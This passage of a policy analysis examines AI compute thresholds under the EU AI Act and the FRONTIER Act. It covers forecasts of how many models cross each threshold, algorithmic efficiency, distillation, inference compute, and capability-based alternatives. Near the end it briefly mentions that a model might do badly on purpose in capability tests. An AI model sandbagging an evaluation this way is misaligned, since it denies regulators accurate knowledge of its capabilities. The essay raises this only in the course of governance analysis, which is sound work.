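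That is a tenth of the compute at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose at all.

Both rates are uncertain, but the rate for efficiency is much more so. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training runs is fourfold to sixfold, while Ho's 80% interval for efficiency is twofold to fiftyfold.

| What the threshold should track | Yearly rate | Where 10^25 ends up after three years |
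|---|---|---|
| Distance from the frontier | 4× | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Distance from the frontier | 5× | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Distance from the frontier | 6× | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| A fixed capability | 2× | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| A fixed capability | 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| A fixed capability | 10× | 10^22 |
| A fixed capability | 50× | 8 × 10^19 |

The last row is not believable. A single Nvidia A100 chip could perform 8 × 10^19 operations in about three days, and nobody has trained a model like GPT-4 that way. A fiftyfold gain may be right for some capability in some year, but it can't have held for three years at every size of model. Even a twofold yearly gain would put the threshold at an eighth of its present level after three years.

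The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so the calculation that supports raising the threshold suits it better. The FRONTIER Act addresses catastrophic risk, which is an absolute standard, so the calculation that supports lowering the threshold suits it better, although the bill would only allow the threshold to rise.

A regulator that adopts the upward reading still has to choose a number. The EU threshold started at a fifth of the largest training run of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, which took about 5 × 10^25 operations. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. A fifth of that is 10^26, the figure that Erben and colleagues recommended to the Commission. Extending the trend gives a threshold more than ten times higher, on the assumption that runs kept growing after Grok 4. They may well have, but developers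 seldom publish the figures, so a regulator would need confidential reports to choose between 10^26 and 10^27.

### How many models are over the line

The usual argument for raising the thresholds is that they will otherwise cover more models than anyone can supervise, but the public evidence for this is thin.

Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 operations to train, and another 22 that might have. The list stops in mid-2025, so its count is a minimum. Only two of the models have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (a "speculative" 1.5 × 10^26). Grok 4 would be a third.

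Many of these estimates are rough. When a developer has disclosed too little, Epoch AI often infers the compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put it above the EU threshold.

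The list also supports an argument against raising the threshold, because its 33 models come from only 12 developers, including several Chinese ones that may not offer these models in Europe. As of mid-2025, the number of providers therefore seems to have stayed within the 5 to 15 that the experts behind the EU's code of practice had assumed. The growth up to then was mostly in the number of models per company, which is easier to supervise because a company can reuse much of its safety programme across models.

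Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how model counts will grow. They start with the total compute used for AI, which they expect to rise about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of an outside forecast of 3.4-fold and a historical rate of 6.3-fold, with the forecast given three times the weight. They allocate 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. They then divide that training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one used about 90% of training compute. The forecast also depends on the share assumed for the largest run, which they sample mostly between 5% and 50%.

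The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets, for the total number of models released by the end of each year.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

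On these figures, raising the threshold tenfold would offset about two years of growth in the count, because the count above 10^26 at the end of 2027 is almost the same as the count above 10^25 at the end of 2025. A delegated act could take one to two years to prepare, so the Commission would have to start on the next increase almost as soon as it had finished the last.

The intervals contain the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, which Kumar and Manning treat as considerable evidence for the forecast. This test is fairly easy to pass, because they fitted the model to data that included those years. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, with 33 models and up to 22 more, is at least consistent with their forecast of 45 for the end of 2025.

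Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. The 2027 figure is close to Kumar and Manning's, but both forecasts draw on the same database of notable models, so any gaps in it would affect both.

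The number of models that a particular law covers could be higher or lower than these totals. Some models are never offered in Europe, and some specialised ones may not count as general-purpose. But the database leaves out obscure models, and companies that modify someone else's model can take on legal duties of their own.

### The cost to smaller developers

In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations cost $7 million. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. If the rental price per operation had fallen at a matching rate since mid-2024, 10^25 operations would now cost under $3 million, though strong demand for chips may have kept rental prices up.

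At that price, the EU's safety programme could plausibly cost more than the training run, but there is little evidence of its actual cost. Kumar and Manning warn of excessive burdens on developers, but they forecast the number of models and don't estimate the cost of compliance.

Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware lets more developers afford to train a model with 10^25 operations but doesn't change what such a model can do. They suspect that Article 51(3) lists hardware efficiency alongside better algorithms because of a misunderstanding. A regulator may still raise the threshold to spare small firms, but it should acknowledge that this means accepting more risk in exchange for less paperwork. It could instead keep the threshold and lighten the duties for less risky models, which is one of the options Kumar and Manning suggest.

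Heim and Koessler give a better reason for raising a threshold. Legislators chose these numbers as a precaution, because they didn't know what large models could do. If regulators test the models above a threshold for a few years and find little danger, they can raise it and concentrate on models they understand less well. The companies' evaluations should help show how dangerous the models are, but the results go out of date as training methods improve. People have used GPT-4, which was trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations, since 2023, but a developer who uses the same compute with the methods of 2026 gets a much stronger model.

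### What efficiency does to a fixed threshold

The case for lowering the threshold, or at least for leaving it alone, starts from the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Nearly every estimate shows this fall, but the estimated rates differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that imply efficiency gains of three- to fourfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) arrives at about 3.5-fold. The high estimates come from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports a weighted average of 60-fold and a median of 16-fold, and forecasts about 20-fold over the following year.

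The range is so wide partly because there is so little data. One common method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reach it over time, and measure how quickly their training compute falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used this method and found yearly reductions from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

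The gains also may not apply equally to small models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In its experiments, the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale, from 6.3 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. The paper estimates that two changes whose benefits grow with scale could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. These are the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

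If that is right, a developer with little compute misses much of the gain, and a regulator can't simply divide the threshold by a thousand after three years. Epoch AI's article converts the paper's results into a 2.23-fold improvement a year at 10^23 operations. At that rate, adjusting a threshold of 10^25 for three years of progress would lower it to about 9 × 10^23. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations and left out better data and training after the main run, which are two of the most likely sources of recent progress.

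Distillation is one way to get better data. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, so the small model gains abilities that it would need more compute to learn on its own. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Since the EU count leaves out the compute used to train the large model, a distilled model can stay under the threshold while doing much of what the large model does.

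Kimi K2, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, outscores a leading model from a year earlier that used about twelve times as much training compute. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it scores about 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was trained with an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 operations, and Epoch AI set its score at 130 when it created the index.

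Matching an old model isn't dangerous if the old model was harmless. The argument for lowering also has to assume that some capability is dangerous in absolute terms and will stay so. Suppose that a model trained with 10^27 operations is the first that can really help someone build a biological weapon. The time until a model below the threshold can do the same is:

years = log(10^27 ÷ threshold) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

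If training efficiency improves tenfold a year, the compute needed for a capability that initially takes 10^27 FLOP falls to 10^26 in one year and 10^25 in two. If efficiency improves threefold a year, those drops take 2.1 and 4.2 years. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 therefore halves the period in which regulators can count on seeing every model with that capability. This seems a better argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25 than for lowering it, since regulators and hospitals could use the extra time to prepare.

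An obvious drawback of lowering the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 operations, as a threefold yearly gain would imply, is that it might well cover hundreds of models, most of them ordinary. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 operations to train.

Lowering the threshold would also work only for a while. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. But such training would eventually move to small clusters that nobody monitors, and if one consumer chip were enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Heim and Koessler treat algorithmic progress as the upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall, because society may also get better at defending itself. In cybersecurity, for instance, AI might help defenders as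 much as attackers.

### Whether compute still indicates risk

A more basic objection is that regulators are adjusting the wrong quantity. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asks whether bigger is always better and whether a model's risks change at a particular amount of compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

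At the time, Hooker headed the research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and would have to comply with such rules, though that doesn't make her wrong. Cohere's policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, is milder than her essay. It suggests thresholds that move over time, additional criteria, and clearer rules for counting operations.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what the thresholds are for. A crude proxy can still work as a first filter, which only has to separate the few models worth examining from the rest. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly supports using compute only to decide which models need scrutiny, and warns against using it to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also defends compute thresholds as imperfect but among the best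 tools available.

The dispute depends partly on how well compute predicts capability. Epoch AI's method of estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores offers some evidence. If its estimates are accurate to within a factor of about two, compute and capability must be fairly closely related. But Epoch AI had to restrict the comparison to models of similar efficiency, and did not try the method on "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So compute looks like a decent guide to capability among similar models of the same generation, but a poor one across generations. Heim and Koessler are right that the two are related, though the relationship changes, as Hooker argues.

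*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, defended thresholds on the grounds that the frontier language models were consistently those trained with the most compute. That argument became harder to defend in 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a very large model. A later Transformer article, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, quotes the analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-4.5's successor, GPT-5, used less pre-training compute.

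The drop in training compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 may have been temporary. According to a September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, OpenAI had concentrated on further training of a smaller model, and GPT-6 probably wouldn't repeat the drop. A threshold used as a filter also doesn't need to rank the two models correctly as long as it catches both. The drop is a much bigger problem for proposals to set the threshold just below the largest training run, because the best model may not be the one that used the most compute.

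Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a policy newsletter article, adds that a threshold rewards developers for using less compute. That must be true of a company planning a run slightly above the threshold. For runs further from it, the effect is probably small compared with the ordinary incentive to save money. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a developer who halves a run of 10^26 operations saves about $35 million with or without a threshold.

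### Compute spent when models run

Developers have also moved compute from pre-training to other uses, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. The EU's cumulative count includes reinforcement learning, so this shift is a problem mainly for Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training compute.

The other is to let a finished model compute for longer on each task, by reasoning at greater length or making many attempts and choosing the best. Training thresholds don't count this computation. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make training thresholds ineffective, because a user might make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives an example in which a capability takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers at once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it makes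 repeated attempts.

The hundredfold saving is an illustration, not a measurement, and it has limits because extra computation often stops helping after a point. According to the 2025 essay, a GPT-4-level model probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its normal computation, though results in one test it presents kept improving up to a factor of 10,000.

Company spending confirms that running models has become more important. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about half its computing power in 2025 to run models and half for research and training, which had taken the larger share the year before. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6-fold. But OpenAI serves about a billion users, so much of this growth comes from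 added customers. A regulator can't learn from these figures how often a small model given a lot of time can match a large one.

Adding the two kinds of compute together would not help. A dense model with 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. If a user lets it make 10,000 attempts at a problem, with 10,000 tokens each, the total is:

(2 × 10^11) × 10^4 × 10^4 = 2 × 10^19

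That may be enough to solve a problem the model would otherwise fail, but it is only two millionths of 10^25, so adding it to the training total would make almost no difference. The amount also depends on what each user does, which the developer can't know in advance.

A regulator could allow indirectly for capabilities gained after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements at this stage can be equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 20 times, and suggest setting the threshold up to about ten times lower as a safety margin. They also want testers to apply all such improvements when they examine a model. This answers the objection for models above the threshold, since testers can let them compute for as long as a determined user would, but it doesn't help with models that fall below the threshold and are never tested. *Beyond Training* accordingly keeps compute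 thresholds as a first screen, but argues that they cannot govern what people do with a model afterwards.

### Relative and capability-based thresholds

A fixed threshold that keeps going out of date could be replaced with one tied to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning describe a rule under which the regulator would identify the largest existing model every three months and, for the next three months, apply the duties to any new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models in each year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number of models above any fixed threshold keeps growing.

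This stability is partly built into the forecast, which assumes that developers will keep dividing their compute among models of different relative sizes much as they did before. Historical counts give the forecast some support, since between 7 and 19 models a year met the condition from 2020 to 2023. But a relative threshold catches more models when the largest models stop growing. In 2024, the largest model in the data was slightly smaller than the year before, and the median estimate jumped to 31.

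A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would rise whenever a company trained a larger model. If one company trained a model with 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26, and a rival's new model trained with 3 × 10^26 would not be covered, even though it would be no safer than if it had been released a month earlier. That is acceptable if a regulator is concerned about unfamiliar capabilities, which appear first at the frontier, but not if it is concerned about a fixed danger.

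Another option is to measure capability directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong. It defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. Because the definition covers systems, it can account for the tools and extra computation that a company adds to a model.

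The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of how such a test would work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led it in September 2026 with 166 points, and the leading score has been rising by about 14 points a year. A model would therefore have needed about 152 points to count as frontier AI, and Kimi K2, at 140, would have been well short. But the scores aren't very exact. The interval around Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 140 is about six points wide, or five months of progress at the frontier, so borderline cases would be open to dispute.

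Capability tests give no warning before training, and developers may game them. Heim and Koessler also object that researchers disagree about which tests are adequate, and that a model might do badly on purpose without its developer's involvement. They would therefore use compute to select models first, and test only those for capability.

Heim and Koessler also considered "effective compute", which multiplies training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. This would account for better algorithms automatically, but the result depends heavily on the estimated rate of improvement. A new model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations has an effective compute of 3.2 × 10^25 if efficiency has doubled every year since 2023, but 4 × 10^27 if it has risen tenfold every year. Until researchers can narrow that range, Heim and Koessler's advice not to use effective compute in regulation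 still looks right.

### Predictability against adaptability

A big advantage of a fixed threshold is that a company can know it before buying chips. Heim and Koessler want regulators to examine at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. Such frequent reviews would keep the threshold accurate but could leave a developer unsure of its duties halfway through a training run. Heim and Koessler add that even a threshold that changes by formula would need occasional correction, because a formula can't account for new knowledge about which models are risky.

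A published schedule, like the one BIS drew up for chips, would be a reasonable compromise for a regulator that wants to follow the frontier, but the forecast behind it could be wrong. For example, Epoch AI expects training runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Longer runs have increased training compute about 1.4-fold a year, so if nothing replaced that growth, the overall increase would slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

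If the regulator had scheduled fivefold yearly increases, the threshold would have risen 25-fold after two years while the largest runs grew only 13-fold, so it would be about twice as high as intended. An unchanged threshold would have been 13 times too low, a much larger error. A schedule makes much less sense for a threshold tied to absolute danger, because estimates of yearly efficiency gains differ too widely to base a schedule on.

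Heim and Koessler also argue that stricter duties call for a higher threshold. A regulator that required only a notice and a standard set of tests could keep its threshold low and unchanged for years. But the AI Act imposes its full set of safety duties at 10^25, and each year that number stays in place, those duties apply to more models that are ordinary for their time.
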